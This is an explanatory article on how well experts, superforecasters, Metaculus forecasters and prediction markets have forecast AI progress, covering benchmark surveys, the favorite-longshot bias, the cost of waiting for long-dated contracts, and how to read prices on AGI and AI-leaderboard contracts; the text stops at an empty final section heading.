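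A second comparison from the same panel uses a sturdier measure. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months, but it doubled in under three weeks. The speed of that jump partly reflects when METR published, and the question stays open until December. Still, the record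 is already within about 20 minutes of the experts' forecast, with over seven months left in the year.

The older and larger record comes from a tournament on existential risks that the institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

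| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters had given these results a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and multiplying their probabilities together would greatly overstate how unlikely they were. The Olympiad question asked for a year, so it could enter the 2025 results only because the gold medal came early. The benchmark scores are less open to that objection, and they also show that forecasters underestimated progress.

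These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide as it did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

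In another series of forecasts, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, accuracy varied by group. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. One possible reason is that superforecasters built their records on politics and economics, where it is usually right to assume that things will change slowly, and the same assumption would lead them to underestimate progress on the MATH benchmark.

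### The 2025 survey

Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). All the questions had the same deadline, so the results don't depend on which ones resolved early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. Where the table shows a second starting value, it is the score after OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey.

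| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
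| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Progress beat the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, but on RE-Bench and FrontierMath the difference was trivial. Forecasters clearly underestimated progress on Cybench. Some had expected companies not to publish high scores on it, because these would suggest that their models could help attackers. On OSWorld, Epoch AI called the median forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later raised the outcome to 72.6%, which makes the forecast look worse. The OSWorld comparison is loose in any case, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year.

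Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Many had argued that labs trained their models with this test in mind and that scores rise quickly once they start to improve. Epoch's analyst still thought these arguments were sound in hindsight and couldn't fully explain why scores stopped near 81%.

The overall FrontierMath median was nearly perfect, but the forecasts changed during the survey. Before o3, the median was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterward it was about 10% above. If the survey had closed in early December, it would have counted as more evidence that people underestimate AI.

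Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, an average of about 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. Even if 150 people gave ranges that contained the RE-Bench score, their success would count as only one test.

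The largest error was on revenue. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error, because many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, more than a third below the actual total.

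Three further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions about a single company are too few to establish a track record.

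The respondents were not a representative sample. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its X account, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. That half made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the respondents who expected such machines later. The later group scored only slightly better, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). The scores therefore provide little evidence that the respondents did well only because they always predict fast progress and happened to be right this time.

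Some well-known believers in fast progress did overestimate it on particular questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of its staff who ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each did worst, relative to other respondents, on a benchmark where he had expected faster progress than occurred. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and predicted revenue of about $17 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underrate benchmark progress and overrate AI's practical usefulness.

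### The Metaculus record up to 2023

That conventional wisdom owes much to Metaculus, where people post probabilities instead of trading. But *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), an early study of the site's AI questions, found one type of question on which forecasters seemed to expect more progress than occurred. It used forecasts taken a quarter of the way through each question's life. For 41 questions on whether some development would happen by a given date, the forecasts implied that about 17.5 would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would have had about a 2.5% chance. Dillon pointed out that they weren't, because a slow year for AI would lower the odds on many at once, and he called the evidence weak.

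This didn't show up in the Brier score, which was 0.2027, while perfectly calibrated forecasters with the same spread of probabilities would have expected 0.2032. Some of the failures had little to do with what AI could do. On one question, performance didn't improve because apparently nobody had tried to improve it. On another, a system met the technical standard, but its makers hadn't submitted it to a journal, which the question required.

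Dillon's 41 date questions suggest that forecasters expected AI milestones too early. Forecasters had given eleven of the questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of his analysis. The lowest value in each probability band implied that about six of the eleven would resolve, but only four had. The seven questions that had resolved in all give the opposite impression, since six did so earlier than forecast, but they leave out the majority that were still open.

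On questions with numeric answers, the errors ran in both directions. Eight of the 16 outcomes were faster or less safe than forecast, and eight were slower or safer. But the forecasters were far too confident. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, about eight outcomes would have landed in the middle half of the forecast distribution, but only two did. The chance of two or fewer landing there would have been about 0.2% for well-calibrated forecasts on unrelated questions.

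In 2023, people disagreed about whether Metaculus was any good at forecasting AI. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, an analysis from March of that year, put the community forecast's Brier score at 0.126 across the whole site. A figure then in circulation for AI questions was 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Metaculus objected in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023) that that figure came from a small subset of questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community forecast scored 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

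Metaculus also noted, fairly, that even a perfect forecaster would on average score worse than 0.207 on questions with true chances between 30% and 70%. When its staff simulated 64 outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, nearly a quarter of the simulations produced a worse score than the real one. So a score of 0.207 doesn't show whether the forecasts were well or badly calibrated, and always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat. In Dillon's smaller set, 27% of the developments happened, and a forecaster who knew that rate and gave it for every question would have scored 0.196. If the 64 questions were similar, the community's forecasts were no better than that, although the weighted version was.

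Nobody knows the final rate in advance, so *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* used a fairer baseline, which forecasts from how often questions in the same categories resolve yes. It found the community forecast better than this baseline on AI and much better across the site. The community forecast scored 0.210 on AI questions and the weighted forecast scored 0.160, both worse than their scores of 0.127 and 0.122 on all questions.

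*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) is the most useful study of the direction of the errors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, commissioned 111 questions for the tournament in 2019, with prize money, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. The questions had numerical answers, so Prieto could find where each true value fell in the forecast distribution. Overall, these positions were consistent with the even spread expected from unbiased forecasts.

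The even spread came from errors that offset each other. Benchmark scores tended to come in above the forecasts, while computing power and counts of new research papers came in below. Economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were also slightly below, but by no more than chance could explain. In a regression, the errors on benchmarks differed significantly from those on each of the other three groups (p < 0.01). When forecasters were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic, with the outcome more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution than in the rest of its lower half.

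Prieto measured accuracy with a log score, which rewards a forecast for placing a lot of probability near the true value. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, and about 30% of them scored below zero. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Scores didn't differ detectably with the time until the answer was known or the number of forecasters. Prize money evidently didn't improve the forecasts, unless the questions were harder than usual.

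Forecasts on an earlier set of Metaculus questions had been better, with an average log score of 1.766 on 11 numerical questions and no sign of bias. For the set's 23 yes-or-no questions, Prieto fitted the kind of correction that Le later used on exchange prices. His result corresponds to a recalibration slope of about 2, meaning that the forecasts were too close to 50%. The confidence interval runs from 1, which would mean no such error, to nearly 7.

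### Do people underrate benchmarks and overrate everything else?

Prieto doubted, with reason, that AI's practical influence was lagging behind its surprisingly fast progress on tests, even though his results fit that pattern. His computing questions drew partly on the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lacked the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Forecasters who got these questions wrong had not necessarily misjudged AI's effects on the world.

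The 2025 survey is a better test because it asked the same people both kinds of question at the same time. Respondents were roughly right about benchmarks, with Cybench the main exception. On wider effects, they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated how worried Americans would become by a factor of three. The claim that forecasters overestimate wider effects was therefore wrong for revenue, at least in that year, and the evidence for it on public concern is a single opinion-poll question.

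The claim that people underestimate progress on benchmarks has more evidence: Steinhardt's forecasts, the 2022 tournament, Prieto's benchmark questions and the expert panel all support it. But these four sources aren't independent, because MATH appears in both Steinhardt's series and the tournament, and one generation of language models raised scores on many tests at once. Also, the forecasters who did worst were generalists, and people who followed AI closely did noticeably better in 2025. Those who followed AI closely may have learned from earlier surprises, or they may equally be people who would have expected fast progress in 2022 too.

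The choice of benchmarks also affects the results, and a fair sample of all AI tests might show a smaller underestimate. People write questions about tests that current models fail and that laboratories care about, where scores have the most room to rise. Tests that companies ignore seldom get a question, and when they do, the result may resemble Dillon's cases in which nobody had tried.

The period covered is another difficulty, because most of Prieto's forecasts came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when AI received far less money and attention than it did later. The increase in spending could have made 2019 assumptions about computing power and revenue too high at first and then too low, even if people's reasoning hadn't changed. The 2025 results come from a single year of fast growth and could look just as dated in three years.

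Unresolved questions could also change the conclusion. Dillon based his finding about yes-or-no questions on 41 of them. When he published his analysis, someone who had written many of the overdue AI questions on Metaculus told him that up to 40 of those would soon be resolved, but eighteen months later they hadn't been.

For traders, the form of the question may matter more than its subject. Forecasters have most clearly underestimated benchmark scores. On Dillon's developments with a deadline and Manifold's yes-or-no markets, they have tended to expect too much to happen, though the Manifold figure covers every topic, and the Olympiad medal and OpenAI's risk ratings are counterexamples. The same person can underestimate how high the best score will be in December and overestimate the chance that a particular company will publish a particular result, in the required form, by a particular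 date. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket usually have to make the second kind of judgment, so one who buys yes on every AI milestone because experts were too low on MATH is relying on evidence about a different kind of question.

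## Are unlikely or distant AI outcomes overpriced?

Traders can buy many unlikely AI outcomes for a few cents. A month-end leaderboard market lists companies that have almost no chance of finishing first, and Kalshi sells contracts on an announcement of AGI within months. Racetrack bettors have long overpaid for unlikely winners, and traders in AI markets may do the same. The closest measurement for AI pools all of Polymarket's technology contracts, so the answer depends largely on what causes the pattern elsewhere and whether that cause is present in AI markets.

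### A bias from the racetrack

Favorite-longshot bias means that bets on unlikely outcomes return less than bets on likely ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe trace the evidence back to a 1949 paper by Richard Griffith on American horse-race bettors. According to *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026), Mukhtar Ali later studied more than 20,000 races and found that bettors overestimated the chances of longshots and underestimated those of favorites.

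Economists disagree about why bettors overpay for unlikely outcomes. Bettors may overestimate small probabilities, treating a 2% chance as if it were 5%. Or they may know the chances and accept an average loss because they enjoy a small chance of a large win, as many buyers of lottery tickets do.

A taste for risk and a tendency to misjudge chances could each produce the same odds on a simple bet to win. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, therefore looked at compound bets such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first and second horses in order. Suppose an exacta needs two things to happen, each with a 10% chance, so that the whole bet has a 1% chance. Someone who knows the chances and likes risk will value it like any other 1% bet with the same payout. Someone who misjudges chances may overestimate each part separately. If they think each 10%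 chance is 13%, they will put the whole bet at 1.69%, so a 30% error on each part becomes a 69% error on the whole. Snowberg and Wolfers concluded from such bets that misjudged probabilities drive the bias.

Disagreement can also make longshots overpriced, even when traders are right on average. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and traders' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 10%. In Manski's model, where everyone bets their whole budget, the price settles at 9.1 cents, because that is where the share of traders who think the contract is underpriced (9.1%) matches its price. Yes contracts cost so little that these few optimists can buy enough of them to set the price. If traders instead had the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, the price would be 5 cents, so this explanation depends on optimists betting heavily.

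Buyers may also lose because sellers know more, or because fees and other market rules discourage people from selling overpriced contracts. The cause determines which AI contracts are affected. A general habit of inflating small chances would affect every cheap contract, while the cost of tying up money would matter only for those with distant deadlines.

### What longshots returned on Polymarket

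Purchases below 10 cents made up 18% of those that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could score, but only 1.2% of the money. These buyers lost 6.3% if every contract counts equally and 19.3% if all the money is pooled, but gained 4.1% if every event (a group of related contracts) counts equally. Buyers at 90 cents or more gained 0.3% to 0.8% by all three methods.

The first two losses differ from the gain because longshots did worse in events that listed many contracts, which lowers the average per contract, and in events where traders spent the most on longshots, which lowers the return per dollar. Longshots were therefore not overpriced in the average event, though the average dollar spent on them probably lost money.

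The 6.3% loss per contract is also fragile. It became a gain of 30.7% when the researchers left out contracts scheduled to close in the last 90 days of the data or later. Someone who did the same calculation at the end of 2025 might have concluded that Polymarket's longshots were underpriced. The pooled loss grew to 24.4% with the same contracts left out. The results are more consistent when longshots are defined more widely, as contracts priced below 20 cents. Buyers of these lost 14.9% per contract, 8.9% per dollar and 4.9% per event.

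Returns also differed a great deal between subjects. The table shows the return on purchases below 10 cents, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Category | Every contract equal | All money pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Tech | −20.7% (−35.7 to −5.6) | −18.9% (−42.3 to 4.5) |
| Politics | −16.3% (−23.3 to −9.4) | −46.2% (−68.3 to −24.0) |
| Crypto | −14.8% (−17.8 to −11.9) | −12.6% (−19.8 to −5.4) |
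| Culture | −26.5% (−35.8 to −17.1) | −18.8% (−43.3 to 5.8) |
| Weather | −25.2% (−32.3 to −18.0) | 24.7% (2.5 to 47.0) |
| Finance | −2.6% (−11.5 to 6.2) | −72.4% (−93.3 to −51.5) |
| Sports | 2.4% (−0.9 to 5.8) | 18.1% (−74.7 to 110.9) |

Tech is the category closest to AI. Buyers of its longshots lost about a fifth of their money by either method, although the pooled interval includes zero, and buyers of its favorites gained about 0.8%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't report how much of Tech is AI. Even the popular contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of 2025 probably accounted for well under 12% of the category. It recorded $31.1 million of volume, compared with the $260 million that buyers paid for all Tech contracts, and Polymarket's volume figures appear to overstate spending.

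A loss of 20.7% is serious for a buyer but matters little to someone reading the price as a forecast, because it means that a 5-cent contract has a 4% chance rather than 5%. Among 100 contracts at 3 cents each, a loss of that size corresponds to 2.4 winners, and one more winner would turn the loss into a gain of about 13%. Long shots on AI have won before, including the Olympiad gold medal in 2025.

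The Tech estimate also isn't weighted by event, an adjustment that eliminated the loss for Polymarket as a whole. Tech events have 4.2 contracts on average, compared with 2.4 across the site, so weighting by event could change the result considerably.

For forecasting, the larger errors were in the middle of the price range. Across all subjects, contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Most categories showed a similar pattern, though sports prices were more accurate. If AI contracts follow it, the xAI contract that cost 32 cents in April was overpriced by several cents, which matters more to a reader than a one-cent error on a 5-cent contract.

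### Do the explanations fit?

If a taste for risk caused the losses, some people should keep buying longshots and losing on them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts by how strongly they had favored longshots over the previous six months, adjusting for how much and what they traded. The top tenth accounted for 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, so the habit persists. But these buyers lost 22.0%, hardly more than the 20.3% that others lost. A small group of committed gamblers therefore can't explain the pattern, though a mild fondness for longshots shared by most traders still could.

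The theory that traders misjudge probabilities fits the middle of the price range well but doesn't easily explain the sports results. People who generally inflate small chances should also do so when betting on basketball, yet sports longshots on Polymarket didn't clearly lose money. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe add that the errors below 10 cents were at most about half a percentage point and not all in the same direction. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the average token bought below 10 cents cost only 1.17 cents, and a buyer can't overpay for it by more than that.

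The market rules that could be examined don't explain the losses either. Longshot buyers lost money even in markets with no reported fee. In some events, Polymarket lets sellers use the same dollar to back sales of several options, because only one can win. This makes it cheaper to sell overpriced longshots, yet buyers lost 25.8% of their money in these events, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. The events differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that cheaper selling increased the losses, but it does make it hard to argue that a shortage of cash among sellers is the main cause.

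Heavy trading did not remove the bias either. Longshots lost 28.7% in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading, compared with 4% to 7% in the other three. A model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen similarly predicts that the bias grows with the number of independently informed bettors. When more of them bet, a given share of the money on a favorite is stronger evidence that it will win, but the odds reflect only the share. By that reasoning, most AI markets could be less biased because they are small.

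### Makers, takers and the one-cent floor

The losses were much larger on Kalshi. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025. It uses the last trade before each contract closed and the last trade at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The bias appeared in both small and large markets and in every year, though it was weaker in 2025. The paper has no AI category.

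The cheapest contracts probably account for much of the loss. A line fitted to all the prices implies that a 5-cent contract is overpriced by about 1.6 cents, a loss of roughly 31%. For the whole band to lose 60%, contracts at 1 or 2 cents must have lost far more. In those years Kalshi's prices moved in whole cents and couldn't go below one. A contract with a 0.2% chance therefore cost at least a cent, and its buyer lost at least 80% on average, even if every trader knew the true chance. Many of the companies listed in a leaderboard market may be overpriced for the same reason.

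Takers, who accept waiting offers, did worse than makers, who post them. The average contract bought by a taker lost 31.5% after fees, against 9.6% for a maker. Both averages can be negative, even though one trader's loss is another's gain before fees, because cheap contracts lose large percentages of small sums. The gap was similar for longshots on Polymarket, where takers who bought them lost an average of 31.2% per contract and makers who bought them lost 3.5%. As a share of all the money spent, the losses were closer, at 22.2% for takers and 17.6% for makers.

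Part of takers' losses is the cost of trading immediately, which doesn't show that the market's forecast is wrong. Suppose an AI contract has a 3% chance of paying out, the highest offer to buy is 2 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 4 cents. The midpoint matches the true chance, but a taker who pays 4 cents loses a quarter of her money on average. Kalshi's taker fee added to this loss. At a price of P dollars, it was 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, or 6.7% of the price at 5 cents but only 0.35% at 95 cents.

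Makers lost on cheap contracts too, and the cost of trading at once can't explain that. Their offers may have become outdated, so that sellers accepted them only after bad news. To check, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed longshots that makers had bought on Polymarket. A day later, these contracts were trading 6.6% higher on average, though by the end they had lost 36.3% of the purchase price. The later trades may have been at sellers' asking prices, so the rise might not have been a profit anyone could collect. Still, there was no sign of the early fall that outdated offers would produce.

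Bürgi and colleagues explain the maker losses with a model in which traders disagree and also shade their estimates toward 50%. If the true chance is q, the average trader believes

q + β(0.5 − q).

The model sets β, which measures the average trader's bias, at 0.09, so the average trader believes that an event with a 5% chance has about a 9% chance. Individual beliefs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. The most optimistic traders accept the sellers' price immediately, while moderate ones post offers and risk finding no partner. With β set to zero, the model predicted that makers would earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, the opposite of what happened. The best-fitting values of β ranged only from 0.06 to 0.12.

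So on Kalshi a slight misjudgment, combined with disagreement and fees, is enough to produce large losses. This doesn't prove that misjudgment is the cause. The model doesn't include better-informed sellers or a taste for risk, and the researchers chose its settings to match the returns they wanted to explain. If traders shade their estimates toward 50%, as the model assumes, the bias should also appear in sports markets, but the Polymarket data don't show it there.

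The bias may persist because exploiting it is risky and hard to do on a large scale. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more on Kalshi earned 2.6%, often in a few days, but the standard deviation of that return was 33%. The markets were also small, with a median of $8,982 staked per contract, so a professional investing a large sum would move the price against herself. This obstacle is at least as large in many AI contracts, such as the thinly traded ones on Arena scores.

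### Distant deadlines

Many of the AI contracts that people quote as forecasts run for months or years, far longer than Kalshi's ten-day windows. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) gave a theoretical explanation for why prices should be less accurate further from the deadline, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced. They then confirmed this with trades from Intrade, an earlier prediction market, where prices were fairly accurate when little time remained and significantly biased for more distant events.

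A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, puts that bias at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for markets with more than 100 days to run. A reader challenged some of the post's other figures, so this one is best treated as approximate.

Le found a similar drift in Kalshi trades up to the end of 2025. His measure was the recalibration slope, which is above 1 when prices are too close to 50%. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month out. If nothing else is wrong with the prices, a slope of 1.32 means a 10-cent contract has a 5.2% chance of paying out. The last column of the table gives the same correction for each subject.

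| Subject | Slope, last hour | Slope, 24 to 48 hours | Slope, over a month | Chance of a 10-cent contract, over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 4.8% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 10.8% |

None of these subjects is AI. Le puts Polymarket's technology launches in a large "Other" group, which he leaves out of his comparison. An AI contract might resemble politics, where slopes were high at nearly every distance and a 10-cent price would imply a probability of about 2%, or entertainment, where distant prices needed almost no correction. Some of the difference between subjects is probably noise, because Le estimates that measurement error accounts for about half of the variation in his detailed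 slopes.

The effect seems to build over weeks and months. Bürgi and colleagues found no steady change in the bias within the last ten days of a Kalshi contract. Polymarket's results are mixed even for contracts bought up to a month before their scheduled close. As that window widens from one day to 30, the loss on longshots grows from 10.9% to 29.9% when all the money is pooled, but a 13.1% loss becomes a 2.4% gain when contracts are weighted equally.

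Polymarket's weather contracts show how much the pattern can vary in a single subject. Qiu and Qiu studied bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. They found that cheap options were overpriced by less than one percentage point 48 hours before the daily peak, while options priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points six hours before it. A month-end leaderboard contract also narrows to one likely winner as the date approaches, so its favorite isn't necessarily underpriced.

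### What it costs to wait

A distant resolution date can distort a contract's price even when everyone agrees on the odds, because the contract ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose an AI milestone has a 2% chance of happening within three years, and traders care only about expected profit and can earn 5% a year on other investments. A dollar invested at that rate would grow to 1.05³, or about $1.158, in three years.

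A yes contract is worth 2 cents on average at the deadline, so it beats earning 5% interest only if it costs less than 0.02/1.158, or 1.7 cents. A no contract is worth 98 cents on average, so it has to cost less than 0.98/1.158, or 84.7 cents, which requires a yes price above 15.3 cents. At any yes price between 1.7 and 15.3 cents, both contracts earn less on average than the interest.

Under this calculation, the price could settle anywhere in that range. If every trader thought the probability was 2%, none would have a reason to trade. But a few enthusiasts who think it is 15% can push the yes price up to 13 cents, and a skeptic who is certain they are wrong still earns more by doing nothing than by betting against them. Traders quickly correct a price that is too low, because yes is a good investment as soon as it costs less than 1.7 cents.

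The range is equally wide at any odds. One yes and one no contract together cost $1 now and pay $1 in three years, which is worth only 86.4 cents today, and the 13.6-cent difference is the width of the range. The odds determine how much of the range lies above or below the true chance. Nearly all of it lies above when the chance is 2% and below when the chance is 98%, and it is split evenly at 50%. The cost of waiting can therefore leave unlikely outcomes overpriced and likely ones underpriced, which is the favorite-longshot pattern again.

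The post on democratic decline used the cost of waiting to argue that markets underestimated a political danger. A reader pointed out that the argument implies the reverse for outcomes priced near zero. By the same reasoning, waiting costs are more likely to make a low price for AGI by a distant date too high than too low.

Exchanges can shrink the range by paying interest on money tied up in contracts. At 4% a year on the amount staked, a dollar earns 12.5 cents over three years, compared with 15.8 cents elsewhere. A trader then gives up 3.3 cents per dollar by holding the contract, and the top of the range falls from 15.3 cents to about 5 cents. The table shows the highest yes price at which skeptics still have no reason to bet against an outcome with a 2% chance.

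| Time to deadline | No interest | 4% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 1 year | 6.7 cents | 3.0 cents |
| 3 years | 15.3 cents | 5.1 cents |
| 5 years | 23.2 cents | 7.5 cents |

Waiting therefore costs traders very little on month-end leaderboard contracts, but on long contracts the exchange's interest rate matters more than almost anything else in the calculation. According to the same post, Polymarket introduced a 4% annual yield on long-term political and geopolitical positions in September 2025. That description doesn't include AI contracts, so traders betting against a distant AI milestone can't assume they will earn the interest.

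The cost of tying up money until a market resolves can't fully explain high early prices. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that prices on Manifold also began too high, even though its play money can't earn interest in a bank. Manifold users may still prefer to put their play money into markets that resolve sooner, although the site long offered loans to reduce that problem. Metaculus forecasters don't stake anything, so they have no such cost.

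### Reading an AGI price

Kalshi's contracts on when OpenAI will announce AGI show how much these corrections could matter. The table gives the true probabilities at which neither Yes nor No buyers could expect to earn more than 5% a year at April 2026 prices, with and without 4% interest from the exchange. The last two columns apply Le's slopes for contracts more than a month from closing.

| Announcement before | April price | True chance, no interest | True chance, 4% interest | Average slope (1.32) | Politics slope (1.73) |
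|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15 cents | 12% to 16% | 14% to 15% | 9% | 5% |
| 2028 | 26 cents | 20% to 28% | 25% to 26% | 20% | 14% |
| 2030 | 44 cents | 33% to 53% | 42% to 46% | 42% | 40% |

Interest lost while waiting for the 2027 contract to settle can explain at most about three points of overpricing. Anything beyond that would have to come from traders' judgment or tastes, and the slopes suggest that it could be large. If the slope for politics applied, the event would be only a third as likely as the price implies. The 2030 contract's price of 44 cents is close enough to 50 that the slopes barely change it, but three and a half years of lost interest could account for an error of 11 points.

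Adding the corrections together would double-count waiting costs, because Le's slopes already include any that affected his contracts. The top of each range is also somewhat too high. A contract can pay yes as soon as the announcement comes, but people betting against it must wait until the deadline, which gives skeptics another reason to stay out.

Waiting costs also affect how an AGI price should change over time. Suppose the true chance of an announcement before 2030 is 33%, and the price is 44 cents only because skeptics can earn more by putting their money elsewhere. A year later, they have less time left to wait, so they will start to bet against an announcement at about 41 cents. The price can then fall three cents without any AI news or anyone changing their mind.

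## Do AI markets give too much weight to the latest news?

A fall in price in the weeks after a product launch doesn't prove that traders overreacted on launch day, because a price can fall without any news. The usual complaint about AI markets is that traders do overreact when a laboratory releases a model or reports a record benchmark score, pushing its price too high, and that the excess disappears over the following weeks.

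To test this, a researcher would measure two price changes for each launch. The first runs from just before the news to perhaps a day after it, and the second covers the next few weeks. Over many launches, the researcher would fit

second change = a + b · first change.

If b is zero, the first reaction was right on average. If b is −0.25, traders overreacted, and a contract that jumps from 30 to 50 cents later falls back to about 45. A positive b means traders moved the price too little at first. The constant a captures any steady drift unrelated to the launch.

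Nobody seems to have published this test for AI contracts. The AI evidence so far is scattered price reports and a short record of which companies led. The measurements of overreaction come from sports and stock-index options.

### From OpenAI to Google to Anthropic

In November 2024 Kalshi opened a contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of 2025, judged by Arena's leaderboard. Kubinec writes in *Prediction markets* that traders broadly agreed at first that OpenAI would win, but its price declined during 2025 while Google's slowly rose. For two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, xAI led both companies at 35%. Google passed 91% shortly after it released Gemini 3 in November and finished the year in first place.

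As 2025 ended, Polymarket traders expected Google to stay in the lead. Kubinec reports that Google was priced at 74% for the end of March 2026 and 65% for the end of June. Anthropic won both months. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026) reports that on August 14, Kalshi's contract for the end of 2026 had Anthropic at 66.2%, OpenAI at 14.5% and xAI at 9.4%. Those prices add up to about 90%, so traders can't have given Google much more than a 10% chance.

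Google then took the lead in October. By the week of November 9, its Gemini 4 models held the top two places on Arena's overall ranking, with Meta's best model third and Anthropic's fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The year-end contract doesn't resolve until December 31, so August's favorite could still win.

Each favorite after OpenAI had recently moved ahead or released something impressive. A company that leads today is more likely than most to lead next month, so this pattern doesn't prove that traders were chasing the news. But leads on Arena are small, which makes it hard to judge how large that advantage is. In that November ranking, Google's best model had 1,526 points and Anthropic's had 1,507. On the usual Elo scale, a 19-point gap means that voters prefer the leading model in about 53% of direct comparisons.

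### What happened around the launches

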